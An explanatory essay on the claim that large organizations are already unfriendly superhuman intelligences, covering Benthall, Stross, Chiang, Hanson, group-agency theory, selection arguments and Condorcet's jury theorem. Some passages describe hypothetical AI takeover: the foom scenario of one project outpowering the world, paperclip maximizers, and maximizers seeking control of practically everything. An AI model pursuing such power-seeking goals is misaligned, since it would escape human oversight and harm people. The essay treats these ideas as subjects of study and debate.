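# Are Large Organizations Already Unfriendly Superhuman Intelligences? The Claim and Robin Hanson's Arguments

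## The claim and the terms it depends on

Some writers on technology claim that large organizations, mainly corporations and states, are already the kind of agent people fear artificial intelligence will become, one that is more capable than any single person and pursues goals that are not ours. Critics of big business use this claim to argue that the danger has already arrived and that worrying about future machines is a distraction. Others, including the American economist Robin Hanson, find it reassuring. They reason that we have lived with powerful organizations for centuries and mostly kept them in check, so perhaps we can live with powerful machines too.

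Sebastian Benthall gave an early and unusually clear version of the claim in 2012, in a short post signed "sbenthall" on LessWrong, an online forum where people were already discussing the risks of very capable AI. He began with the forum's argument that machines are getting smarter, and that a smart enough machine will realize that more intelligence would help with almost any goal, so it will try to improve itself and seek the resources to do so. Unless somebody takes precautions, the machine probably won't share human values, and the result could be a disaster.

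Benthall did not dispute the logic. He thought a related problem deserved more worry, because the world is already full of "probably unfriendly supra-human intelligences" scrambling for computing power. He meant organizations. His case has four premises:

1. Organizations have goals. Economists model them as having preferences all the time.
2. They are smarter than people, at least in the skills that their goals call for.
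3. They enhance their own cognition. An organization that can raise money can buy computers, hire analysts and pay for AI research.
4. Their motives may be so unlike human motives that they are, in his word, "mean".

Benthall defined an organization as people coordinated for some purpose, together with the information technology they use. His argument depends heavily on including the technology. His example was the American pharmacy chain CVS. When a customer swipes a loyalty card to buy toothpaste, the company records the purchase, and its software mines the records for patterns in how to stock shelves and set prices. No individual could do that. Without computers, the parts of an organization can exchange thoughts only as fast as people talk and type. Because the definition includes computers, an organization that owns a thinking machine has many of the advantages that people expect of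 the machine.

The premise about motives is the weakest of the four as Benthall presented them. He wrote that if the rest was true, we should be concerned about whether any of these organizations was mean, but he stopped there to see how readers responded to the first part. So "probably unfriendly" rests on an assumption borrowed from the AI case, that a nonhuman mind is unlikely to want what humans want. It isn't obvious that this applies to an organization made up of humans. One reader objected that an organization acts mostly through its members, which limits how far it can pursue goals they would hate.

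### The terms

In an earlier interview, Benthall had asked Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Singularity Institute, a small research group concerned with AI risk, whether Google was a superhuman intelligence. Muehlhauser replied that by intelligence he meant **optimization power**, the ability to achieve one's goals across a wide range of environments and constraints. Many animals are faster or stronger than humans, but humans farm, build cities and have walked on the Moon, while chimpanzees have done none of this. Under this definition, breadth matters as much as success. A thermostat nearly always reaches its set temperature, but only in one room and only by switching the heating on and off.

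**Superhuman** means better than the best individual human, but the word is of little use unless someone names the task. A pocket calculator, for example, is superhuman only at arithmetic. Muehlhauser used the stronger sense, "better at nearly all tasks", when he doubted that any company qualified. Benthall wanted to count only the skills that are relevant to an organization's goals, so much of their dispute over versatility is about which sense to use.

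An agent is **unfriendly** if fully pursuing its goals would destroy or badly damage what humans value, even if it bears no malice. The stock example is the paperclip maximizer, an imaginary machine whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible and which would turn all the metal in the solar system into them. A company might have an unfriendly goal but do little harm because rivals, courts or its own staff keep it far from pursuing that goal fully. People who compare companies with AI often confuse whether a goal is unfriendly with how much damage its owner does.

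Economists supply **principal** and **agent**. The principal is the party who wants something done, and the agent is the party hired or built to do it. A homeowner who pays a builder is a principal, and has the usual principal's trouble of not being able to see behind the plaster. A corporation stands on both sides of this relation, since it is an agent for its shareholders and a principal to its employees. (Writers on AI also call anything that acts in pursuit of goals an "agent", whether or not it works for somebody. The claim that organizations are agents uses the word in that looser sense.)

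**Foom** is the forum's slang for a sudden local intelligence explosion. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*, reprinted a description of it by Hanson, who doubts that it will happen. A single AI system and its small supporting team, with resources that are tiny on a global scale, find a big innovation in the design of the system's software. The improved system helps them find more innovations quickly, while everyone else, including rival AI projects, improves much less. Within hours to months the project is more powerful than the rest of the world put together. Hanson has compared its position to that of the first team to build an atomic bomb, if that team had been able to conquer the world with it. Because a foom is local, the term doesn't cover thousands of firms and laboratories becoming enormously more capable side by side, even though that would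 change the world very fast.

### Where the idea comes from

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), made the comparison in the 1950s, long before Benthall's post. *The Human Use of Human Beings* warns against handing decisions to machines that learn, because such a machine is in no way obliged to decide as we would have. Wiener ended the warning by extending it to organizations. When people serve in one as "cogs and levers and rods", he argued, it matters little that the parts are human. He called bureaus, laboratories, armies and corporations "machines of flesh and blood" and considered them as dangerous as the monkey's paw, the talisman in W. W. Jacobs's horror story that grants its owners' wishes to the letter and ruins them.

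Wiener claimed less than Benthall did. He argued that anyone who hands a decision to a machine or a bureau without first examining how it will decide is still responsible for the result. He did not say that a bureau is cleverer than the people in it.

The modern version of the claim comes mainly from two science fiction writers, who both made it in December 2017. In *Dude, you broke the Future!*, a talk at a hackers' congress in Leipzig, Charles Stross said that artificial intelligence had arrived sometime between 1553 and 1844, in the form of the "very old, very slow" AIs called corporations. In 1844 a British law let anyone register a company for a fee, where founders had previously needed a royal charter or an act of Parliament. A company is a legal person with goals and something like a life cycle, and it can replace its employees, including the chief executive, much as a body replaces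 cells.

The part of Stross's talk most relevant to unfriendliness is his distinction between a company's overt and implicit goals. The overt goal may be to make electric cars or beer, but he argued that every company has the same implicit goal of bringing in revenue, which is its equivalent of paperclips. A company usually gets revenue by making its product, but sometimes it is easier to change the world so that money arrives regardless. Stross's example was car makers lobbying for laws that favor cars over trams. He said the car business, together with oil, road building and insurance, forms a paperclip-maximizing ecosystem that kills about one and a quarter million people a year.

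Stross's picture is vivid but has some weak points. He said that revenue is as vital to companies as breathing is to mammals, but mammals breathe in order to do other things, and few people would call breathing their goal. He also reported that the typical lifespan of a company in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms, had fallen from 60 years in the 1950s to under 20, largely because companies take one another over. "AI overlords" is a strange name for large companies if they are taken over that often. This sounds closer to the world Hanson describes, where competition limits what the powerful can do.

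Ted Chiang's essay *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear* (Chiang, 2017) appeared the same month. It criticizes a scenario of Elon Musk's in which an AI told to pick strawberries ends up destroying civilization. In a reply that Salon (2017) quoted at length, Chiang wrote that a technology start-up also pursues a goal with single-minded focus, grows exponentially and crushes competitors until it has a monopoly, or would like to. We are already surrounded by machines without insight, he wrote, and "we just call them corporations". He granted that the people in charge are presumably capable of insight, but thought that capitalism does not reward them for using it. Another passage, which a reader copied into the discussion thread *Corporations are robots, my friend* (2017), discusses the word "friendly". Chiang found it ironic that people planned to align the goals of future machines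 with human goals when nobody had done anything to align Facebook's or Amazon's goals with the public good.

Boing Boing (2017), a blog whose own writer shares the "slow AI" view, argued that technology billionaires who fear runaway machines are projecting onto computers their fear of the companies they nominally run. Even if they are, the fear could still be sound, and someone who has watched a company slip out of his control might be a good judge of the risk. Scott Alexander, a blogger who takes AI risk seriously, answered Chiang the next month in *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018). He accepted much of the likeness. Evolution optimizes for reproduction, capitalism for money and politics for electability, and a future AI will naturally resemble them in some ways because they are all non-human optimizers. But the post is a rebuttal, and he warned that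 anyone who takes the comparison too far will go badly wrong.

Mishra (2025), in *Corporations as Paperclip Maximizers*, borrowed the image from Stross for a discussion of AI and education.

### Two opposite conclusions

Robert Miles, who makes videos explaining AI safety, noticed that people who accept the comparison tend to disagree about what follows from it, mostly along political lines. Some conclude that corporations threaten human values just as a misaligned AI would, and that we should control them far more tightly or get rid of them. Others point out that corporations have helped make humanity vastly richer over two centuries, with side effects they consider fairly minor. If that is what a misaligned superintelligence does, they see no reason to worry about AI. Miles set this dispute aside and focused on people with a more practical idea, that the way we handle companies might teach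 us something about handling AI.

A commenter on Benthall's post also proposed trying to make North Korea, Microsoft or the United Nations friendly first. The commenter argued that we have more time to work on them than we would have with an AI undergoing an intelligence explosion, that we can study them as they are, and that we can understand their goals. Anyone who can't make these organizations friendly would have no hope of doing so with a machine. Another commenter replied that organizations may well be the harder case, because people lie to each other, embezzle and forget, whereas a computer's processor gets reliable data from its memory chips.

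"Organizations are the real danger" is a judgment about organizations, and "AI is no more dangerous than organizations" is a judgment about AI. Neither follows from the other, though they are easy to confuse because both are used to dismiss worry about AI. Someone who thinks that corporations are wrecking the planet, and that advanced AI would be like a corporation but faster, has good reason to fear AI. Stross needed a further belief to dismiss that fear, and in 2017 he saw little evidence that self-directed, human-like AI was coming any time soon. That forecast never depended on anything about companies, and progress since then has overtaken it.

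Benthall drew both conclusions. He worried about organizations, and he said in the title of his post that he was not worried about the singularity, the forum's term for the moment when machine intelligence takes off. In the discussion he explained that if several superintelligences already exist, a new artificial one would have to compete with all of them. The existing ones would have to be strong for this to work, but not benign. One reader agreed that organizations do harm but was not reassured about AI. The reader argued that unfriendly organizations had killed tens of millions of people, but that everybody knows about them and many people fight them, while a hostile AI would be sudden and irreversible, and even the people trying to build AI were ignoring the danger.

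Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, is the best-known defender of the reassuring conclusion. Muehlhauser, who took the risk of an intelligence explosion far more seriously, called him one of the idea's most informed critics. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, recorded in September 2019, Hanson held that it was the wrong time to put a lot of effort into AI risk, because we would know more about the problem later. In Hanson and Hanania (2023), *Waiting for the Betterness Explosion*, a podcast episode, he counted firms as "superintelligences" that already exist and improve only slowly, and he took this as a reason to think foom unlikely from the start. He argues that law, competition, social norms and politics keep even very powerful organizations largely under control. He makes a separate argument about generations in his 2012 comment on *Intelligence Explosion*,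 a paper by Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, where he treats advanced AI as one more case of descendants who outgrow their ancestors.

Benthall seems to have reached his view independently of Hanson. In the replies to his post, one reader told him that his claim sounded like a position of Hanson's that Muehlhauser and Salamon had already addressed in a footnote. Muehlhauser also replied, pointing him to a long debate about foom between Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI theorist who did most to spread the idea. Benthall looked through the summary and a few of the posts, and said he found Hanson's side largely compelling.

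## Whether an organization has goals of its own

Benthall's claim requires organizations to have goals, and the worrying version requires goals that the people inside them do not share. If a company's goals are just those of its owners and managers, it is a tool in human hands, perhaps a dangerous one, and anyone who fears it really fears those people. *The UFAI among us*, a LessWrong post older than Benthall's ("UFAI" is short for unfriendly AI), asks readers to imagine an AI built out of people, each doing part of a task, and to consider whether it would be any less likely than other AIs to develop goals far from those of its parts. The post adds that most readers probably belong to such a system already, since a corporation is one.

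### When a group counts as an agent

The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit worked out the best-known account of how a group could have goals in their book *Group Agency* (2011). Building on it, List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, gives three conditions that an agent of any kind must meet:

1. It has states that represent how things are, which serve as its beliefs.
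2. It has states that represent how it would like things to be, which serve as its desires or goals.
3. It can act on its surroundings in pursuit of those goals and in line with those beliefs.

List's example is someone who believes there is tea in the kitchen, wants some, and goes to get it. A company with a sales forecast, a target and staff who can raise production meets the conditions about as well. The conditions don't require consciousness, and many animals and robots also meet them. List calls group agents a special case of artificial intelligence that runs on social hardware instead of electronics.

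List thinks organizations can literally have goals. On his view, "Microsoft intends to increase profits" describes the company itself, not just its managers or shareholders. Economists explain firms, and some scholars of international relations explain states, with the same models of rational choice that they apply to individuals. If we can't explain what something does without attributing goals to it, List argues, we have provisional grounds for believing that it really has them, much as we believe in gravity because physics needs it. Many groups fail this test. The pedestrians on a street are not an agent, and List says the same of workers on strike, who act together but remain separate decision makers. A group can quarrel internally and still be an agent, as long as we need to treat it as one to explain its overall behavior.

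A group can meet all three conditions and still want exactly what its members want. For example, a sailing club may expect fine weather, want to hold a race and hold one, and every member may have wanted the race too. Benthall's claim requires a **group agent** in a stronger sense, a group whose beliefs and goals nobody could infer from those of its members one by one. List and Pettit's main evidence that such groups exist comes from a puzzle about voting.

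### Three directors and a purchase

Suppose that three directors are deciding whether their company should buy a rival. They have agreed to buy it if, and only if, it is worth the asking price and the company can safely borrow the money. They vote as follows:

| | Worth the price? | Safe to borrow? | Buy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adams | Yes | No | No |
| Baker | No | Yes | No |
| Clark | Yes | Yes | Yes |
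| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each director's answers are consistent, but the majority's are not, because the board has found that both conditions hold and then refused to do what it had agreed to do if they held. Pettit (2003), in *Groups with Minds of Their Own*, calls this the **discursive dilemma**. The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager had already described how it arises in courts. Two of three judges may find that there was a contract, and two that the defendant's behavior would have breached it, while only one finds both and therefore thinks the defendant liable.

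The board has to resolve this inconsistency, since lenders or shareholders may ask for its reasons. It could follow the votes on the two premises and buy the rival against the wishes of Adams and Baker. Or it could follow the vote against buying and change its official view of a premise, perhaps by declaring the loan unsafe when two directors think it is safe. Either way, the board must hold at least one view that most of its members reject. That view depends on how they voted on the other questions and on the board's procedure, so two boards with identical votes could make opposite decisions.

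A cleverer voting rule won't get around this. List and Pettit proved in 2002 that, when questions are logically linked in this way, no rule can meet all of four conditions:

- It accepts any combination of individual opinions, provided that each person's opinions are complete and consistent.
- It always gives the group complete and consistent opinions.
- It counts everybody equally.
- It settles each question only by people's opinions on that question, and in the same way for every question.

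Requiring a larger majority restores consistency but often leaves the group without an opinion. With three linked questions, a threshold above two-thirds rules out contradictions. A board of three would then have to be unanimous, and because Adams, Baker and Clark don't all agree on any of the questions, the board would have no opinion on them.

A group's decision can also differ from its members' views more than it does in the table. Pettit imagines a company owned by its workers, who must decide whether to give up a pay raise to fund protection against electrocution. They agree that the sacrifice makes sense only if the danger is serious, the protection is effective and the loss is bearable. Each of three workers doubts a different condition, so all three oppose the sacrifice, but each condition still has a majority of two to one. A chairperson who took a show of hands on each condition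 and deduced the decision from the results would announce that the workers had chosen to give up the raise.

The votes don't have to happen on the same day, either. Groups often decide things one at a time without agreeing on the reasons, and Pettit points out that sooner or later a question will come up that their earlier decisions have already settled. A board might promise its lenders in January to cut the company's debt, promise the staff in March that nobody will lose a job, and discover in June that the only way to keep both promises is to sell the head office. The board might never have approved the sale if it had voted on that question alone.

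This supports Benthall's argument less than Pettit's title suggests. The group's view still depends entirely on its members' opinions, taken together, and on a procedure that people adopted. The workers' unwanted sacrifice follows from three propositions, each believed by most of them, so it is hardly an alien purpose. Directors can also vote strategically. If Adams sees that his Yes on the price will help commit the company to a purchase he opposes, he can vote No on the price too. The price question then fails by two votes to one, and the board rejects the purchase, as the majority wanted. The dilemma shows that a group's views can differ from its members' views, but not how often or by how much.

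### Whether the goal is profit

Most people who say that companies have goals of their own mean profit. List suggests that a profit-maximizing firm may be a better example of the economists' self-interested rational agent than any human. Whether real firms fit this description depends on what the law requires of their directors, what benefits their managers, and how the firms behave.

Delaware's corporate law is the most important in the United States because many of the largest companies are registered there. In 2010 a Delaware judge held that the directors of Craigslist, the classified advertising site, had accepted a duty to promote the company's value for its stockholders when they chose a for-profit form. "The 'Inc.' after the company name has to mean at least that," he wrote. Some lawyers conclude that every ordinary company must put shareholders' wealth first. The legal scholar J.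 S. Liptrap argues in *Delaware Chancery Weighs In on Maximizing Shareholder Value* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2024) that this is only the default. In two recent cases another Delaware judge, Vice Chancellor Laster, remarked that a company's charter can set a different purpose. For example, if the charter limits a company to running a river ferry, the directors can't close the ferry and build a toll bridge, however profitable the bridge would be.

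Laster's remarks were not binding, and the law professor Stephen Bainbridge doubts that a company can opt out. Liptrap finds it significant that Delaware's legislators were amending their corporate law around then, partly to undo another of Laster's decisions, and left this one alone. On either reading, people set the goal: founders accept it when they choose their company's form, and if Liptrap is right, they can write a different goal.

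One of those two cases shows how a company can be bound to a goal that many of its owners may not share. In *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg* (Laster 2024), James McRitchie sued the directors of Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. He argued that sensible investors spread their money across the whole market, so they gain little if Meta increases its profits by pushing costs onto the rest of the economy. He concluded that directors who serve their stockholders should do what is best for the economy as a whole. Laster dismissed the suit because directors owe their duties to stockholders as investors in that one company. He thought no Delaware court had said this before because it was so basic. In effect, the directors must run Meta as if its stockholders owned shares in nothing else. Yet according to the complaint, whose facts the court had to assume were true, institutional investors with broadly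 diversified holdings owned 75% of Meta's publicly traded shares.

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder and chief executive, held only 13.6% of the company's stock, worth about $67.6 billion, but his shares carried enough votes to control it. McRitchie argued that Zuckerberg's incentives dominate Meta's direction. If so, his own goals would explain most of what Meta does, and there is no need to look for a separate company goal.

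Meta's other directors had a stake too. The company required those who were employees to hold at least $4 million of its stock, and the rest at least $750,000. This gave them a reason to care about the share price, which isn't the same as profit. In 2021 Meta made a profit of $39.3 billion and spent more than $44 billion buying back its own shares, which left the remaining stockholders with a larger percentage of the company. For managers, a key measure was engagement, because people who use the platforms more see more advertisements. Shareholder value, the share price and engagement usually rise and fall together. When they don't, it is hard to say which one "the company" wants.

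Yudkowsky's *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, gives a skeptical account of how firms behave. An executive may pass up a gain for the company out of fear of personal legal liability, or because of other things going on in their life. Corporations sometimes act as if they wish to survive, and sometimes as if their executives were lazy in the face of competition. Their employees will not do literally anything to save them. Even if a company assassinated a rival's chief executive, the people who took the greatest legal risks would not get all of the benefit. Outsiders can often see a better way for a company to make money than the one it is taking, which would be very odd if the company were maximizing profit.

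Yudkowsky grants that some corporations, such as tobacco companies, have often acted psychopathically toward the outside world. But they still consist of people, who might balk at being turned into paperclips. A large firm will probably try to make a profit, but it is much less likely to sacrifice everything else for it.

### Doubts about coherence and intention

Yudkowsky also has a more technical objection. Theorists often describe an ideally rational agent as maximizing expected utility, which means it scores every outcome, weights each score by how likely the outcome is, and takes the action with the highest average. According to certain theorems, any agent whose choices obey some rules of consistency must behave as though it did this. He argues that corporations' choices don't obey these rules.

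One of the rules forbids circular preferences, and boards can easily break it. Suppose Adams's first choice is to build a factory, his second is to pay a dividend, and his third is to repay debt. Baker's order is dividend, debt, factory, and Clark's is debt, factory, dividend. By two votes to one, this board prefers the factory to the dividend, the dividend to repaying debt, and repaying debt to the factory. Whoever sets the order of the votes can therefore decide the result. The Marquis de Condorcet described cycles like this in the eighteenth century.

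Yudkowsky adds that people don't meet the conditions either. So a firm's incoherence doesn't make it less of an agent than its founder, though it distinguishes the firm from the imaginary paperclip maximizer.

Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi (2026) go further in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They argue that the great systems of modern life, such as markets and bureaucracies, "lack anything that can reasonably be described as intentionality", and that the same is true of present AI. In their account, these systems process information through what they call coarse-grainings, summaries that leave out most of the detail so that strangers can coordinate. Examples include prices, census categories and the grades of grain in nineteenth-century Chicago, which let buyers trade without inspecting every load. The owners of the grain elevators learned to mix just enough good grain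 into poor grain to qualify for a better grade, profiting at the farmers' expense. The farmers felt robbed by the system, but the elevator owners' intentions are enough to explain what happened.

Shalizi (2010) had earlier written in *The Singularity in Our Past Light-Cone* that markets and bureaucracies show an implacable drive to expand and to draw in more of the world. He chose the word "drive" because "agenda" and "purpose" seemed too anthropomorphic for things so strange.

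Farrell and Shalizi's best evidence comes from government. They draw on Herbert Simon, a founder of both AI research and the study of administration, who with two colleagues examined American agencies of the 1930s and 1940s. The Work Projects Administration, which gave jobs to unemployed people, had to choose between stimulating the economy and helping the unemployed immediately. The War Production Board had to weigh military needs against civilian ones. Neither agency had a common scale for comparing its aims, and officials at every level kept revising the aims and the means. In China, central officials have rewarded or sidelined provincial administrators according to their province's GDP growth, so lower-level officials have learned to doctor the figures, and their superiors look for figures that are harder to doctor. Describing growth as the Chinese state's goal therefore leaves out much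 of what its officials do.

Much of the disagreement with List is about what counts as an intention. List requires only states that work like beliefs and goals, and a ministry with a budget, a policy and a staff has those. Farrell and Shalizi don't define the word. They also treat markets and bureaucracies together, although a market, unlike a ministry, has nobody in charge who could adopt a policy for it. Their cases show that an agency can have conflicting aims, which is different from having none. Even if they are right, their view isn't very reassuring, because something with a relentless drive to expand may be dangerous whether or not we call the drive a purpose.

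### From thermostats to maximizers

Asking how consistently an organization pursues a goal is more useful than asking whether it has one. Grace (2022) describes a scale for this in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* ("x-risk" is short for existential risk), though she devised it for AI systems. The utility maximizer, at the far end of the scale, always does whatever best serves a fixed measure of value. For many such measures, it has a reason to want control of practically everything, because practically everything could be of some use.

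Grace argues that nothing physical can be a perfect maximizer, because the calculations are intractable. She therefore calls anything that pushes toward a goal a **pseudo-agent**. A thermostat is at the low end of the scale, and one that also opens and closes the windows is a little higher. A system far above both keeps a room at 68 degrees by upgrading the house, paying for research, influencing the culture and building a vast mining empire. Humans may not be very far up the scale, but she thinks they are far enough up to be alarming.

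A **weak pseudo-agent** makes some outcome much more likely but acts less like a maximizer than a human does. Grace imagines one made entirely of rules of the form "if X, then do Y". It might reliably tidy a house, but it would not look for strange new ways to do it, and nothing in it would push it to become more single-minded. She suspects that people often prefer this. She notes that employers would often rather have staff who predictably follow the rules than staff who help the company succeed in unforeseen ways. If she is right, organizations deliberately hire people who keep them from becoming pure maximizers.

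A ministry belongs near the weak end. A pensions ministry, for instance, works largely by rules. It pays a pension to applicants who are old enough and have paid in for long enough. An official who tried a bold new way to make old age happier would probably get into trouble. The ministry can't abandon pensions for more promising work. Like the Work Projects Administration, it may also have several aims and no agreed way to trade one off against another.

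A firm comes closer to having goals of its own, mainly because its managers can measure different options in money. They can compare a factory with an advertising campaign, drop a product, or enter a business that the founders had never heard of. That looks much more like searching for new ways to reach a goal. Still, most of the firm's employees follow procedures, and its executives have the limits that Yudkowsky described.

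An army's place on the scale depends on whether there is a war. In barracks, it follows drills and standing orders and is close to the ministry. In the field, it has one overriding objective and an enemy who punishes predictable behavior, and many armies train officers to find another way when the plan fails. It also seizes ports, builds roads and requisitions supplies, which is the kind of resource-gathering people fear from a maximizer. But a government normally chooses the objective, and the army normally stops when the government makes peace. Armies sometimes overthrow their governments, but the ambitions of a few officers usually explain the coup better than any goal of the army as a whole.

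### Whether selection could supply a goal

An organization might still have goals that nobody in it chose if competition put them there. Firms that lose money close, while firms that make money grow and produce spin-offs. After enough rounds of this, the survivors might all behave as if they craved expansion, whatever their founders had wanted. Yudkowsky (2007), in *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices*, was answering a prediction of this kind. Perry Metzger had written that there will be selection pressure wherever resources are limited and competitors can pass on their characteristics. Yudkowsky asked how much pressure, and turned to an equation from evolutionary biology named after George Price:

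change in average characteristic = covariance(relative fitness, characteristic)

Relative fitness is how many offspring something has compared with the average. The covariance is large when having more of the characteristic goes with having more offspring. In this simple form, the equation holds only if offspring inherit the characteristic.

An invented example shows how much the spread of a trait depends on inheritance. Suppose that half of all firms are ruthless and half are gentle, and that before closing, each ruthless firm founds 1.2 new ones on average and each gentle firm 0.8. If we score ruthless firms as 1 and gentle firms as 0, the covariance is 0.1. With perfect copying, the ruthless share rises from 50% to 60% in one generation and reaches about 98% after ten. Now suppose that a new firm has a 60% chance of taking after its parent and otherwise turns out the opposite. The ruthless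 share rises to 52% in the first generation and never reaches 53%. Ruthless firms have the same advantage as before, but poor copying wipes out most of the gain in each generation.

Yudkowsky thinks that real corporations copy themselves poorly, because much of a company's personality comes from its key officers, and chief executives can't be duplicated. DNA is copied with about one error per hundred million letters in each generation, so a gene with a 3% advantage can take 768 generations to spread and still be intact for another gene to build on. Even if corporations copied themselves that accurately, he wrote, they would be at most ten generations into the process.

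Yudkowsky argues that the complex features of corporations come mainly from human intelligence, and that selection by bankruptcy explains only a little more. Bankruptcy does remove incompetent firms, but he compares this to the way we are less likely to see stars that blew up soon after they formed. Nobody expects stars to have evolved complicated internal machinery for burning longer as a result.

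One reader replied that a successful idea can spread from company to company without anything like biological reproduction. The objection is fair, since rivals can copy a pay scheme within a year. Another reader doubted that companies copy each other often. He wrote that advocates had been urging American manufacturers to adopt statistical quality control since the 1930s, but few had done so even after the creation of a national quality award in 1987. A manager must also choose to copy a rival's scheme, and may have no idea what the company will be like after ten years of it.

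Yudkowsky's argument also covers only complex adaptations, and a third reader pointed out that simple ones can matter a great deal. Attending to money is a simple adaptation. After a single round of bankruptcies, most surviving firms will bring in more than they spend, even if half the founders only wanted to make beautiful furniture. So part of Stross's picture holds, since competition can make companies pursue revenue without anyone having decided that they should. But giving a company an elaborate purpose that none of its directors knew about would take far more selection than companies have ever been through. States have been through even less, because there are only about two hundred of them and they seldom cease to exist.

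## Which tasks organizations do better than any person

Benthall's second premise was that organizations are smarter than people, at least in the skills their goals require. "Smarter" is too broad to test. Boeing designs airliners that no engineer could design alone, but if it needed a good sonnet, it would do best to find an employee who writes poetry and have that person write it alone. It is easier to ask, for each kind of task, whether an organization does better than the best individual human, and why.

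### Speed, collective and quality superintelligence

In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished three ways for a mind to surpass ours. *Superintelligence 5*, a guide for an online reading group on the book, points out that a baker can likewise improve by baking a cake faster, baking more cakes or baking better ones.

- A **speed superintelligence** does what a human mind does, but much faster.
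- A **collective superintelligence** consists of many smaller minds working together. It does best at jobs that they can split up and do at the same time.
- A **quality superintelligence** can do intellectual work that humans can't manage in practice, much as humans can do things that chimpanzees can't. It need not be any faster.

An organization looks most like what Bostrom calls a collective superintelligence, which he defines as a system that vastly outperforms every present-day group across many very general fields. No existing company or state can qualify, because each is one of the groups it would have to outperform. AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent* therefore describes corporations as strong examples of collective intelligence and treats collective superintelligence as hypothetical. Bostrom's definition leaves open how a company compares with the best individual.

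People can't gain much speed by working together. AISafety.info notes that no number of them could program an operating system in one minute, or play great chess at one second per move. Robert Miles explains why in *Why not just think of AGI like a corporation*, using two terms from computer networking. **Throughput** is how much work a system does in a given time, and **latency** is how long a single item takes. Companies, like a disk full of data sent by post, have high throughput but very high latency. A thousand clerks can add up a very long list of numbers far faster than one clerk because each takes a piece of the list, but they can't speed up a simulation in which each second has to be calculated from the one before. Miles thinks this slowness is a large part of why governments can control corporations at all.

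The reading guide gives the example of someone stealing chewing gum from Target, the American retail chain. An employee can step in as quickly as any other person could, but the chain has to do its clever thinking about guards, procedures and incentives months or years earlier.

Miles left AI systems out of his comparison to keep it simple, but Benthall's definition of an organization includes its information technology. With software included, an organization can be superhumanly fast at the tasks it has automated. A trading firm's software, for example, can buy and sell shares in far less time than a person takes to blink. Tasks that have to wait for a committee will usually take longer than they would take one member working alone.

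### What pooling adds

The Marquis de Condorcet published the **Condorcet jury theorem** in 1785. Suppose a group votes on a question with one right and one wrong answer. Each voter has the same chance of being right, which is above one half, and voters make mistakes independently of one another. Then the majority is more likely to be right than any single voter, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the group grows.

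If each voter is right with probability p, and the number of voters n is odd, the chance that the majority is right is

P = Σ C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over every k from (n + 1)/2 to n

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k voters are right. Take three voters who are each right 60% of the time. All three are right with probability 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.216, and exactly two with probability 3 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.432, so the majority is right 64.8% of the time. With 101 such voters, it is right about 98% of the time. On average 60.6 of them vote correctly, and this number usually varies by only about five, so it rarely falls as low as 50.

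The theorem also implies that a majority vote is less accurate than a single voter when each voter is wrong more often than right. If each of the 101 voters is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right about 2% of the time.

Independence is the hardest condition to meet. If all 101 voters copy their answer from the same newspaper, and the newspaper is right 60% of the time, the majority is also right 60% of the time. In a more realistic case, the available evidence points to the right answer on three-quarters of questions, and each voter is right 70% of the time on those. On the other quarter, the evidence misleads everyone, and each voter is right only 30% of the time. Each voter is still right 60% of the time overall.

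| Voters | Majority right, independent errors | Majority right, partly shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 3 | 65% | 64% |
| 11 | 75% | 71% |
| 101 | 98% | 75% |
| 1,001 | almost 100% | 75% |

In the last column, a larger group becomes almost certain to get the ordinary questions right and the misleading ones wrong, so its accuracy can never rise above 75%. Eleven independent voters could reach that level.

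Employees of the same company form their opinions far from independently. They read the same reports, often have similar training, and know which answer their boss wants. A company can reduce this problem by hiring people who make different mistakes and asking for their opinions before they hear one another's, but no arrangement helps with a mistake that everyone in the industry is making.

### What coordination costs

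People who are building something together need to communicate with each other, while voters hardly need to. Each person in a group of n can pair up with n − 1 others, which counts every pair twice, so there are n(n − 1)/2 possible pairs. Ten people make 45 pairs and a thousand people make 499,500, so a group 100 times as large has 11,100 times as many possible conversations between two people.

Organizations avoid most of those conversations by having a hierarchy. If everyone except the chief executive has one boss, a thousand people need only 999 reporting lines. But information can get lost as it moves through the hierarchy. If each manager supervises about ten people, a message between two junior employees in different divisions may have to pass through five managers on its way up and down. If each manager passes on 90% of what matters, only about 59% of it arrives.

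The physicists Geoffrey West and Luis Bettencourt found, in data on more than 23,000 publicly traded companies, that profit per employee shrinks as the number of employees grows. West blamed bureaucracy. One of Benthall's readers cited this result against him. A reply, *What is the relevance of profit per employee*, pointed out that the largest companies are still very good at making profits for shareholders, and that an AI could face diminishing returns too. A company with ten times as many employees that makes a third less from each of them still makes almost seven times as much money. Profit is also a poor measure of thinking, because a company can raise it by buying a rival or by having a popular brand. West and Bettencourt's finding is evidence that companies become less efficient as they grow, but it doesn't show a limit to what a large organization can do.

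### Experiments with groups

AI Impacts' *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence* surveys experiments comparing groups with individuals, in which the groups mostly did better. In a 1932 study by Shaw, groups of four solved reasoning and word problems much more often than people working alone. On two problems that nobody solved, most of the suggestions that groups rejected were wrong, and someone other than the person who made the suggestion usually spotted the mistake. Gurnee found in 1936 that groups completed mazes faster and with fewer false moves than individuals.

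Adding people does not always help. Thorndike (1938) found that groups were better than individuals at solving crossword puzzles but not at making them. Taylor and Faust (1952) had people play a version of twenty questions, and groups of four did no better than groups of two. Earlier research had found that newly formed groups were no better than individuals at detecting lies, but McHaney and colleagues (2015) found that groups whose members had worked together before did better than newly formed ones.

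These results don't show that groups are superhuman, because a group can beat an ordinary individual if only one member finds the answer and the others can see that it is right. If each of four people has an independent 30% chance of solving a puzzle, there is a 76% chance that at least one of them will solve it, even though no member has become more capable. Beating the best individual is much harder, and an average individual's score is little help in judging whether a group can do it.

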